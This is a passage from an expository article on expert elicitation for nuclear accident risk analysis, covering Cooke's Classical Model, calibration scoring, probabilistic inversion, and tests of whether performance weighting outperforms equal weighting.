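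The new estimates are not independent of the old ones, however. Lydell, a co-author, had served on the original panel. Sallaberry and colleagues also derived the chance that a crack or leak leads to a large break from the 2008 report, using geometric means of the answers panelists gave two decades ago. The decrease therefore reflects fewer cracks and leaks, which plants can count.

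## Weighting experts by tested performance

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method that tests the experts, unlike the pipe-break study, whose panel was not tested. The analyst asks experts questions from their own subject, called calibration questions, and gives more weight to those who do well. Cooke named the method the Classical Model because it borrows from classical statistical testing. In the 1990s he and his colleagues applied it to panels in a joint study by the NRC and the European Commission.

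### Panels on the effects of a release

The study concerned two computer codes, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe, both completed in 1990. Each starts with a release of radioactive material and estimates where the wind carries it, how much reaches people and how many of them fall ill or die. NUREG-1150 had covered little of the uncertainty in these estimates. According to Gregory and Harper, later studies covered more but mostly used distributions supplied by the codes' developers. The two commissions wanted distributions from outside specialists, and in 1991 they agreed to share the work.

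Selection committees in the United States and Europe chose 68 experts, two of whom sat on two panels. The table uses the counts from *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000).

| Panel | Example of a target question | Experts | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atmospheric dispersion | How concentrated is the plume at its center, at a given distance downwind? | 8 | 77 |
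| Deposition | How fast does iodine settle on a meadow? | 8 | 87 |
| Deposited material and external doses | What share of the outdoor dose does a person in a basement receive? | 10 | 505 |
| Food chain, animals | How much of the caesium a cow eats reaches its meat? | 9 | 80 |
| Food chain, plants and soil | How much strontium does grain take up from the soil? | 6 | 244 |
| Internal doses | What fraction of swallowed plutonium enters the blood? | 9 | 332 |
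| Early health effects | What dose kills half the people who receive it? | 10 | 489 |
| Late health effects | How many cancer deaths follow a given dose to 100 million people? | 10 | 106 |

The procedure closely followed that of NUREG-1150. For every quantity, each expert gave three values: a 5% point, a median and a 95% point.

Goossens and Cooke give some of the combined results in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation dose.

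| Quantity | 5% point | Median | 95% point | 95% point ÷ 5% point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid whole-body dose that kills half of adults, in gray | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Lifetime chance of fatal cancer per gray | 3.5% | 10% | 28% | 8 |
| Share of a cow's daily caesium intake in each litre of milk | 0.10% | 0.55% | 2.2% | 22 |
| Settling speed of 1-micrometre particles on a meadow, in cm/s | 0.0054 | 0.11 | 2.6 | 480 |
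| Lifetime chance of fatal thyroid cancer per gray | 0.0000069% | 0.059% | 7.1% | 1,000,000 |

The experts on late health effects all relied on the same records of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Their medians for most cancers were therefore close, but this agreement is weak evidence that they were right. They differed more on the 5% and 95% points, which the records constrained less.

These published results give every expert equal weight. The sponsors chose this because the project did not aim to compare weighting methods, and because they wanted to keep different modelling approaches in the result. But the staff also asked calibration questions so that analysts could calculate performance weights separately.

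### Turning the answers into code inputs

The sponsors required that the experts' answers not change the models in the codes, and that the staff follow the usual rule of asking only about observable quantities. These requirements conflict because many code inputs are abstract numbers that modellers use to fit a curve to data. The analyst therefore has to work backward from the experts' answers to the inputs. Kraan and Bedford (2005) call this probabilistic inversion in *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*.

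In a simple example with invented numbers, a computer code assumes that the share of radioactive material left on a leaf after t days is e^(−kt). Nobody can measure k directly, so the analyst asks an expert what share will be left after 10 days. The expert's 5% point is 10%, the median is 30% and the 95% point is 60%. Solving for k gives 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05 per day. Less material left means a higher k, so the expert's 5% point for the share left becomes the 95% point for k.

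Suppose the analyst also asks about 30 days, and the expert gives a median of 10%. In the model, the share left after 30 days is the cube of the share left after 10 days, so a median of 30% at 10 days implies a median of 2.7% at 30 days. No distribution for k can reproduce both of the expert's medians. The expert may well be right and the formula too simple, but the first ground rule prevents the analyst from changing the formula.

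The analyst knows the model G and the experts' distribution H for its output, and looks for an input distribution F that produces H when passed through G. There may be no such F, or many, so the analyst also needs rules for finding the closest fit and for choosing among multiple solutions. The project's analysts did this for 33 models.

In *Processing Expert Judgements in Accident Consequence Modelling*, Cooke and Kraan (2000) compare experts' estimates of contamination in root crops with the results of a model fitted to those estimates. The model divides the crop and its surroundings into compartments, with coefficients for how material moves between them. Experts estimated the concentration in the edible part at harvest if the material had landed on the plant 15, 30, 60 or 90 days earlier, and the coefficients were fitted to their answers. For caesium that landed 15 days before harvest,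 the fitted coefficients reproduced the panel's three values exactly. For caesium that landed 90 days before harvest, they gave a median less than a quarter of the panel's, so the coefficients did not always represent what the experts had said.

The staff also asked how quantities were related, for example how likely caesium in the crop was to be above its median if strontium was above its own. An answer of 50% means the two are unrelated, and 100% means they always go together. These links matter for the same reason as the link between Livermore's earthquake parameters a and b. For strontium that landed 90 days before harvest, the ratio of the 95% point to the 5% point was 223 when the analysts kept the links between the inputs, and about 1,700 when they treated the inputs as independent.

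### Statistical accuracy

The Classical Model gives each expert two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for information. It calculates the first entirely from calibration questions.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain the idea with an expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, about one true value should fall outside its range. Such an expert would miss three or more values 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The lower the figure for an expert's number of misses, the harder it is to believe that the expert's probabilities are right.

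The full score also uses the median, so it can detect an expert whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four ranges: below the 5% point, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% point, and above it. The true answers should fall in these ranges with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

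The analyst counts the answers in each range and divides by the number of questions, N, to get the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The difference between s and p is:

I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I(s,p) is zero if the shares are ideal and grows as they move away from the ideal. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s,p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2N × I(s,p).

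Take two invented experts who answer the same 20 questions:

| | First expert | Second expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers in the four ranges | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| True answers inside the 90% range | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| I(s,p) | 0.044 | 0.311 |
| 2N × I(s,p) | 1.78 | 12.45 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.62 | 0.006 |

Both experts are somewhat overconfident, since 18 answers should fall inside their ranges. But a well-calibrated expert would often do as badly as the first by chance, and as badly as the second only about 6 times in 1,000.

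A difference of four answers has changed the score by a factor of about 100. With ten questions and the same shares, the two experts would score 0.83 and 0.10, a factor of only about 8. The score measures how strong the evidence of poor calibration is, and the same pattern of errors is stronger evidence over more questions. This is reasonable in a statistical test, but it makes an expert's weight depend partly on how many questions the analyst happened to find.

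Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into small differences in score. The chi-square approximation is poor with only ten questions, and no one can score 1 with fewer than 20, because 5% of the number of questions must be a whole number. They also describe two experts who give identical 90% ranges for ten questions. One has exactly the right median for four questions, yet scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. This is because the formula places an answer equal to the median in the range below it, and a median's closeness to the truth does not raise the score. Both experts are well calibrated, and an analyst should treat them that way.

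### Information and weights

An expert can be well calibrated but uninformative. Someone who knows nothing about a percentage could give 5, 50 and 95 every time, and those estimates would be useless even if the true values fell in each range as often as they should. The information score therefore rewards concentrated distributions.

For each question, the analyst chooses a background range, usually the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, extended by 10% at each end. For a percentage it can simply be 0 to 100. The expert's three values divide the background range into four parts, which take up shares r₁ to r₄ of its length. The information score for the question is:

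p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The expert's overall information score is the average over the questions. If the values cover several powers of ten, the analyst measures lengths on a logarithmic scale. The true answer affects this score only through the background range, so experts can raise it just by moving their three values closer together.

Suppose all 20 questions in the example ask for percentages. The first expert typically answers 30, 50 and 70, which divides the range into shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The second typically gives the narrower answer 40, 50 and 60, with shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information:

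| | First expert | Second expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.34 | 0.007 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |

The second expert's answers are twice as informative but receive almost no weight. If that expert had given 49, 50 and 51 with the same accuracy score, the information score would have been 3.2 and the weight still only about 5%. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes this effect as intentional. Accuracy scores can differ by many powers of ten, while information scores usually differ much less, so the information score mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

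The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' whole distributions for the target questions. If the first expert gives a 5% chance that some dose exceeds a limit and the second gives 40%, the weighted result is 5.7%. With equal weights it would be 22.5%.

The last part of the method is a cutoff, and experts whose accuracy is below it get zero weight. The analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cutoff, scores the resulting combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the combination the highest product of accuracy and information. In the example, a cutoff between 0.006 and 0.62 would give the first expert all the weight. In a variant called item weights, an expert's weight also changes from question to question, so someone who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question has less influence there.

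The cutoff often removes most of a panel, which troubles people who have paid for ten experts and end up with one. Cooke and Goossens reply that an expert given zero weight is not necessarily worthless, and may only have repeated what others contributed, with some added noise. Analysts can drop one expert or question at a time to see how much the result depends on it. In a study of Dutch office rents, Cooke and Goossens dropped each of 16 calibration questions in turn. Half of the time, the combined distributions changed about as much as the experts differed from one another, because a small change in one expert's score had altered who was above the cutoff.

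### Why the score rewards honest answers

An expert who knows that a test will determine their influence might give answers they do not believe to improve their score. The Classical Model is meant to make this pointless. If an expert deliberately gives very wide 90% ranges and all 20 true answers fall inside them, with 10 above the expert's medians and 10 below, the accuracy score is only 0.24, because such ranges should miss about one answer in ten. The wide ranges also reduce the information score. Ranges that are too narrow reduce the accuracy score instead.

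The information score has no upper limit, and the accuracy score never quite reaches zero. Without the cutoff, the second expert could therefore match the first one's weight by giving extremely narrow ranges, in this example about 10⁻²⁶ percentage points on each side of the median. The cutoff gives such answers zero weight.

Cooke proved that when the cutoff is above zero, experts maximize their expected weight over a large number of questions only by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Cooke and Goossens tried instead to choose whatever weights gave the combined assessment the best score. They found that these weights no longer reflected individual performance, so a better-calibrated expert could get less weight than a worse-calibrated one.

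In practice, the proof holds only approximately for a test of 10 or 20 questions, and it assumes that experts care only about their weight. Someone who works for a reactor company might answer the calibration questions honestly to gain influence and then lower their estimates on the target questions, which nobody will score. Hanea and Nane mention that some analysts mix calibration and target questions in random order, mainly because tired experts concentrate less toward the end. Mixing would also make this manipulation harder, at least when the experts can't tell which questions already have answers.

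Another defense is that everyone can check the calculation. Cooke and Goossens want the parties to agree on the method before anyone knows the result, so that anyone who later rejects the result has to explain what was wrong with the method. They contrast this with SSHAC's approach, which they describe as a census of opinion. Under the Classical Model, an outlier who does well on the test can outweigh everyone else.

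### How the joint study's experts scored

Specialist institutes, including Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, helped write the joint study's calibration questions (Cooke and Goossens, 1999, *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*). The 2008 review lists the results for seven sets of questions, with the accuracy score of the performance-weighted combination in the last column.

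| Subject | Experts | Calibration questions | Accuracy of the combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 8 | 23 | 0.90 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.52 |
| Wet deposition (by rain) | 7 | 19 | 0.25 |
| Animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 |
| Internal doses | 8 | 55 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 |

Most of these scores are good, but they overstate how well the method performs, because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights. The list has no scores for external doses or for the late health effects panel, which gave the million-fold range for thyroid cancer.

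In the dry deposition study, experts were tested on measured settling speeds, and 13 of the 14 true values were above the median of the equally weighted panel. The panel as a whole had underestimated how fast material settles, which the experts' answers alone could not have shown. One expert had done much better, and the method gave that expert all the weight.

Every expert on the soil and plants panel did badly, so no weighting could help. The analysts re-examined the questions and answers but found no reason, and Cooke and Goossens attributed the result to the small number of experts and bad luck. Luck alone is a poor explanation, since a well-calibrated expert would score as low as 0.0001 only once in 10,000 tests. The experts may have been overconfident, or the questions may have been unsuitable. Without the test, users of the panel's estimates would have had no warning of a problem.

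### Choosing calibration questions

Calibration questions should require the same kind of reasoning as the target questions, and the almanac questions that NUREG-1150 used for practice do not. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, and that their scores do not predict how they perform in their own field. This finding supports Brothers's objection to the overconfidence correction in the pipe-break study.

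Hanea and Nane classify calibration questions by subject and by timing. A question can be about the target subject or a neighbouring one, and it can ask for a prediction that can soon be checked or a past result that the experts have not seen. The best questions are predictions about the target subject. For example, a panel estimating childhood vaccination rates in 2030 could meet in November and estimate recent rates that will appear in an official report in December. Past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort, although analysts sometimes have nothing else. To test experts on a parasite new to one species of oyster, analysts asked about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the same species.

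Experts should not know the answers to the calibration questions, but they should know enough to reason about them. A European study of space debris failed on this point by asking how many tracked pieces of debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers went up and down almost at random, so the test did not measure the expertise that the study needed.

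The calibration questions should also match the target questions in format. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities were related. If a study covers several disciplines, the calibration questions should cover each of them, or the analyst should set up separate panels. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15 if there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts have at least a day.

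One or two specialists usually help write the questions, and they then can't serve on the panel. The people who will use the results also have to accept the test. Cooke and Goossens ask them whether an expert who was confident and wrong on the calibration questions should have as much influence as one who was informative and accurate. Someone who thinks the questions are irrelevant can reasonably answer yes, and Cooke and Goossens say the analyst should then combine the experts' judgments another way.

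### Why the test uses quantities instead of rare events

Cooke also proposed a version for events that either happen or do not. Experts assign each event to a probability bin, such as 10% or 20%, and the analyst checks how many events in each bin occur. According to Hanea and Nane, analysts have rarely used this version, partly because it needs many more calibration questions. It needs more because each event has only two possible outcomes, while the answer to a question about a quantity can fall into any of four ranges.

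The event version is almost useless for very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives each of 20 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance when the true chance is 1 in 100. The expert is wrong by a factor of ten, but there is an 82% chance that none of the events will happen and the expert's record will look perfect. An analyst would need about 300 such events to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one happen, or about 3 million if the true chance were 1 in a million.

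Analysts can partly avoid this by asking for a count, such as how many times a type of pump will fail in 10,000 attempts to start it, and comparing the answers with plant records. But the comparison works only for failures common enough to have records, and an expert who does well on pumps may be no better than anyone else at judging how often a reactor vessel bursts.

A Dutch study of flood defenses came closer to testing the right skill. For the calibration questions, experts estimated the ratio of predicted to measured water levels about 2 meters above the baseline. For the target questions, they estimated the same ratio above 3.5 meters. They were extrapolating within one physical system, and the test covered its less extreme conditions. Good scores at 2 meters are evidence about judgment at 3.5 meters if the same processes govern both, which an analyst has to establish separately.

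The method also provides little information about the far ends of a distribution. Its scores depend only on the 5% point, the median and the 95% point. Above the 95% point, the standard calculation spreads the remaining 5% of probability evenly up to the end of the background range and gives anything higher zero probability. A value with a 1 in a million chance of being exceeded would therefore lie almost exactly at the end of that range, which the analyst usually sets by adding 10%.

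## What tests show about experts' accuracy and about weighting them

Researchers can't score experts on events too rare to observe, so most tests use quantities that someone could look up or measure. Winkler and colleagues reviewed these tests for the NRC in 1992 and found that people usually understate their uncertainty, though experts in some fields do not.

### Ranges that miss too often

In the best-known experiments, Alpert and Raiffa asked graduate business students almanac questions. The students gave a low and a high value for each quantity, and Alpert and Raiffa defined those values differently for different groups.

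| What the low and high values meant | Ranges that should miss | Ranges that missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 99% points | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% points | 0.2% | 40% |
| Lowest and highest possible values | 0% | 47% |
| Astonishingly low and high values | About 0% | 38% |

In the second row, the truth fell outside the range 200 times as often as it should have. If the misses were evenly split between the two ends, the value that students called the 99.9% point was about an 80% point. How the range was defined made little difference to how often it missed. This is a problem for risk analysts, who often need the far end of a distribution and can't assume that an expert's 99.9% point differs much from the same expert's 99% point.

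Feedback helped, but not enough. Three further groups saw their results after ten questions, and their misses fell from 34% to 19%.

The way questions are asked also affects how well people do. Koriat and colleagues found that people were better calibrated after listing reasons for and against their answers, and nearly all the improvement came from the reasons against. Selvidge found that people did better when they gave the central values first, which contradicts the usual advice to start with the extremes. Overconfidence increases as questions get harder.

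### When experts do better

Experts' results vary widely between fields, and sometimes within one:

| Experts and task | Ranges that should miss | Ranges that missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space engineers, reliability of space systems | 10% | 44% |
| Physicists, speed of light, 1875–1958 | 2% | 11% |
| Weather forecasters, minimum and maximum temperatures | 25% | 21% |
| Weather forecasters, average temperatures and rainfall up to five days ahead | 2% | 30% |

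The physicists were overconfident about their own measurements, so knowing a subject in depth does not prevent overconfidence. The forecasters in the third row were well calibrated. So were forecasters in Chicago, whose stated probabilities in 17,514 predictions of rain almost exactly matched how often it rained. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day, have good data, soon learn whether they were right, and gain from being right. But the forecasters in the last row, who had to spread probabilities over fixed intervals, did about as badly as students answering almanac questions.

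Financial experts did badly at a task that may have been close to impossible. In Stockholm, 72 people assigned probabilities to five ranges of price change for each of 12 shares, two weeks ahead. The bankers did worst. All but three participants would have scored better by always giving the five ranges equal probability.

The NUREG-1150 panelists were as overconfident as other groups when they answered almanac questions for practice. This is only weak evidence about their reactor estimates, because almanac scores do not predict performance in an expert's own field. But reactor experts have few of the forecasters' advantages when they estimate the probability of a core melt.

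### Repair times and a benchmark with eight teams

Nuclear analysts can check some of their judgments against plant records. Mosleh and colleagues compared experts' repair-time estimates from risk assessments with repair times from operating histories. In 11 of 12 cases, the experts' mean was within a factor of four of the recorded mean. Nine of the 12 estimates were too high, which errs on the side of caution. But the experts underestimated how much average repair times varied across plants and components.

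This is a fairly good result for quantities that plant staff encounter regularly. It doesn't show that experts can estimate the frequency of a pipe break within a factor of four, because nobody at a plant has seen many large breaks.

A European exercise tested the analysts' modelling as well. Eight teams independently estimated how likely the auxiliary feedwater system of a French reactor was to fail. Amendola's 1986 account gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest at each stage:

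| Stage | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- |
| Each team works alone | 25 |
| Teams compare their qualitative analyses but keep their own fault trees | 36 |
| Teams share a fault tree but use their own data | 9 |
| Teams share both the fault tree and the data | About 1 |

The teams' estimates still differed after they compared notes, and converged only when the teams adopted the same fault tree and then the same data. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the teams had broken the problem down. Analysts who ask a panel to estimate the branches of a single tree will never see this uncertainty, however carefully they question its members.

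Teams that put the same numbers into the same tree will get the same answer whether or not the tree is right, so their final agreement does not show that the answer was correct. The exercise could not measure accuracy because, as Winkler and colleagues point out, nobody knew the system's true failure probability.

### Estimated and actual core damage

The most direct test of reactor PRAs is to compare the core damage frequencies they estimate with the accidents that have happened. Commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, with three accidents that severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about 150 accidents per million reactor-years.

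The next table shows what to expect if every reactor in the world had the mean frequency that NUREG-1150 gives for one of two plants. These frequencies include internal causes and fire but not earthquakes.

| Plant | Core damage per million reactor-years | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surry | 51 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Peach Bottom | 24.5 | 0.5 | 1.4% |

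Critics of PRA conclude that its estimates are too low. The observed rate is three times the estimate for Surry and six times the one for Peach Bottom. Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents would raise the rate further, since three cores melted at Fukushima, as would including partial fuel melts at early reactors such as Fermi 1. Critics also point out that a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident, while many risk studies covered only failures inside the plant.

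Defenders reply that a PRA describes one plant at one time. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no close equivalent in the West, and neither Surry nor Peach Bottom faces Fukushima's tsunami risk. Owners also changed their plants after each accident, so the old rate should overstate today's risk. The United States has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If every U.S. plant had Surry's estimated accident frequency, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 20%, so having had one is not surprising.

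The defenders are right that the world record can't refute the estimate for a particular plant. With only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the rate also runs from about 31 to 440 per million reactor-years, which includes Surry's figure and starts just above Peach Bottom's. But the argument about repairs is weaker than it looks, because the repairs followed accidents that analysts and owners had failed to prevent, and there may be more such accidents. The record is better evidence against using a few carefully studied plants to represent the whole world than against the event-tree method itself.

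### How many trials a small probability needs

Even a perfect safety record takes a very long time to support a low estimate. Suppose an analyst wants to show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the chance were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of no accident in n reactor-years would be 0.9999ⁿ. The analyst needs n large enough to bring this down to 5%:

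n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

The world's roughly 440 power reactors would have to run for 68 years without an accident to reach the required total of about 30,000 reactor-years. A single accident during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. Supporting a figure of 1 in a million would take nearly 7,000 years without an accident.

It is almost as hard to tell which of two experts is right. Suppose one estimates the accident frequency at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the other at 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 reactor-years pass without an accident. The first estimate implies a 37% chance of this outcome, and the second implies 90%. The outcome is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely under the second estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

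Performance weighting avoids this problem by testing experts on other questions, but it is worthwhile only if the experts who do well on those questions also do well on the target questions.

### The record of 45 panels

Cooke and Goossens collected the results of 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to falls from ladders. They compared weighting each panel's experts by performance, weighting them equally, and relying on the best expert alone. They ranked these methods by the product of statistical accuracy and information, the same measure that sets the performance weights.

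Performance weighting beat both equal weighting and relying on the best expert in 27 panels. In another 15, it gave one expert all the weight, so it was identical to relying on the best expert. Equal weighting came first in one panel and the best expert in two.

Equal weighting was usually well calibrated. It was more statistically accurate than the best expert in 25 of the 45 panels, but more informative than the best expert in only two. Averaging experts who disagree produces wide ranges, which are more likely to contain the true value than narrow ones but may be too wide to help with a decision.

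These results favor performance weighting because Cooke and Goossens used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them.

### Testing the weights on other questions

Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked the new combination on the question he had removed. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels. A method with no real advantage would do at least that well 21% of the time, so the result was inconclusive. Lin and Cheng then applied the same approach to more panels. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 panels, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

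Cooke objected that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) repeats his example of a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. They do equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by 4 to 1, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the missing tail, which now has only a 32% chance under the forecast. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head.

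The effect is real, but the example is extreme because the tosses split exactly evenly. With eight heads and two tails, the first expert would get almost all the weight whichever toss the analyst removed.

Later researchers held out more questions. Cooke split 13 panels' questions in half, set the weights with each half and tested them on the other. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split for 62 studies. Colson and Cooke used 33 newer panels and set the weights with 80% of the questions. If a panel had ten questions, they set the weights with eight, tested them on the other two, and averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose the eight. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this analysis to 49 panels.

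| Analysis | Questions held out | Performance weighting ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | About a fifth | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues | About a fifth | 42 of 49 panels |

If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win at least 26 of 33 panels only about once in 1,000 tries. But the choice of split affects how strong the evidence looks. When Colson and Cooke used only 20% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting won 19 of 33 panels, which could easily be chance. They had good reasons to prefer 80%, because weights based on two or three questions are very unstable and unlike those in a real study.

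The advantage of performance weighting was also smaller than the original comparisons suggested. Performance weighting typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weighting when tested on the same questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out questions. In a panel called San Diego, it scored less than half as high as equal weighting.

Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting because its ranges were narrower. On held-out questions in the 49 panels, its average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so both did well. However, these tests used few questions and would miss moderate overconfidence. Narrower ranges are probably worth a small loss of accuracy for a decision that depends on typical values, but a regulator worried about the top 5% of a distribution could reasonably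 prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

### Whether the experts really differ

In 2015, the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised the more basic objection that unequal weights were unlikely to help much, because reliable and valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. Cooke answered with data from past panels, and Bolger and Rowe replied that only experiments could settle the question.

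Part of their objection can be tested with existing data. If experts' scores differ only by luck, or because someone was tired that day, it shouldn't matter which expert gave which answer. Cooke and colleagues therefore shuffled the answers within each panel to create artificial experts, each combining one person's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. Each shuffle used every answer once. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels and scored the artificial experts.

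If only luck were involved, the real panel's average accuracy should be above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 cases. It was above that level in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. So most panels probably contain people who are consistently better or worse than their colleagues, at least on that panel's questions.

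Shuffling can't show that someone who is good at calibration questions will also be good at the target questions.

The weights can be unstable even when experts really do differ in performance. One of the 49 panels had 20 experts on ice sheets and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 13 of the questions at a time, and repeated this for all 560 possible sets of 13. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the test supports performance weighting as a general method but doesn't validate the weights in any particular study.

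### Averaging ranges or averaging distributions

Analysts who choose equal weights also have to decide what to average. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but lies outside both. Averaging the whole distributions keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 panels, averaging the experts' percentiles gave results so overconfident that a statistical test would reject them at the 5% level. The pipe-break staff's geometric means are percentile averages on a logarithmic scale.

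The choice of averaging method also affects single best estimates. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. Averaging their medians gave 533, while averaging their distributions and then taking the median gave a number close to 200.

Across the 49 panels, the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as far as the median of the equally weighted distribution. So most of the improvement came from averaging whole distributions, which requires no calibration questions. Performance weights reduced the error by roughly another 12%.

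### A trial on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, tested performance weighting on people who were not in Cooke's group of studies. They used estimates from 58 volunteers in eight groups, who had answered 13 questions by email about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Each volunteer made a private estimate, saw and discussed the others' estimates, and then made a final private estimate.

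Only 23 of the 58 had a statistical accuracy score above 0.05. These scores are very sensitive, because one extra miss can lower a score from 0.93, the highest possible, to 0.53.

The table gives the median result for the eight groups. The performance weights are item weights with a cutoff.

| Method | Statistical accuracy | Information | Accuracy × information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging the ends of the ranges | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 |
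| Equal weights on whole distributions | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Performance weights | 0.36 | 1.68 | 0.60 |

Performance weighting made the distributions more informative without changing their median accuracy. But Hemming and colleagues set and tested the weights on the same questions, so this comparison has the same bias as the original 45-panel comparison. For some groups, weighting with a cutoff also produced best estimates that were further from the truth than a typical individual's. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting is not guaranteed to improve estimates, and that calibration questions are mainly useful for checking whichever combination the analyst uses.

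### When calibration questions are related

The accuracy score assumes that the calibration questions are independent, but often they are not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the example of a panel on political violence, where eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks rose everywhere that year for a reason nobody could have foreseen, a well-calibrated expert's estimates would be too low on most of the eight. The score would count each of these as a separate mistake, when the expert had made only one.

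Calleo estimated how closely the questions were related in three published studies:

| Study | Calibration questions | Equivalent number of independent questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political violence | 21 | 11 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 |

These figures depend on assumptions about how the relationship weakens as questions become less alike. Under other reasonable assumptions, the political violence questions are equivalent to 8 to 15 independent ones.

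The effect on scores can be large. In Calleo's simulations with 100 strongly related questions, the usual score fell below 0.05 for 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, rather than the expected 5%. Calleo also rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies, and three-quarters of them scored below 0.05 under the usual assumption. If the questions were counted as half as many, the share would be 53%, so most experts would still look overconfident.

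According to Winkler and colleagues, Cooke had warned of this problem in an early study of atmospheric dispersion. All eleven experts failed the calibration test on 36 questions, but the test exaggerated the evidence against them because the measurements were not independent. Related questions may also help explain why every member of the joint study's soil and plants panel scored so badly.

Related questions weaken the case for performance weighting. When an analyst randomly splits them into two sets, the same surprise affects the answers in both. As Calleo notes, an expert who happened to anticipate it will do well on both sets, and this will look like general skill. The shuffling test could have a similar problem. Someone who overestimates attacks in one region will probably overestimate them in others, and will look consistently worse than colleagues even if the difference wouldn't extend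 to another subject.

### Nearly all the weight on one or two experts

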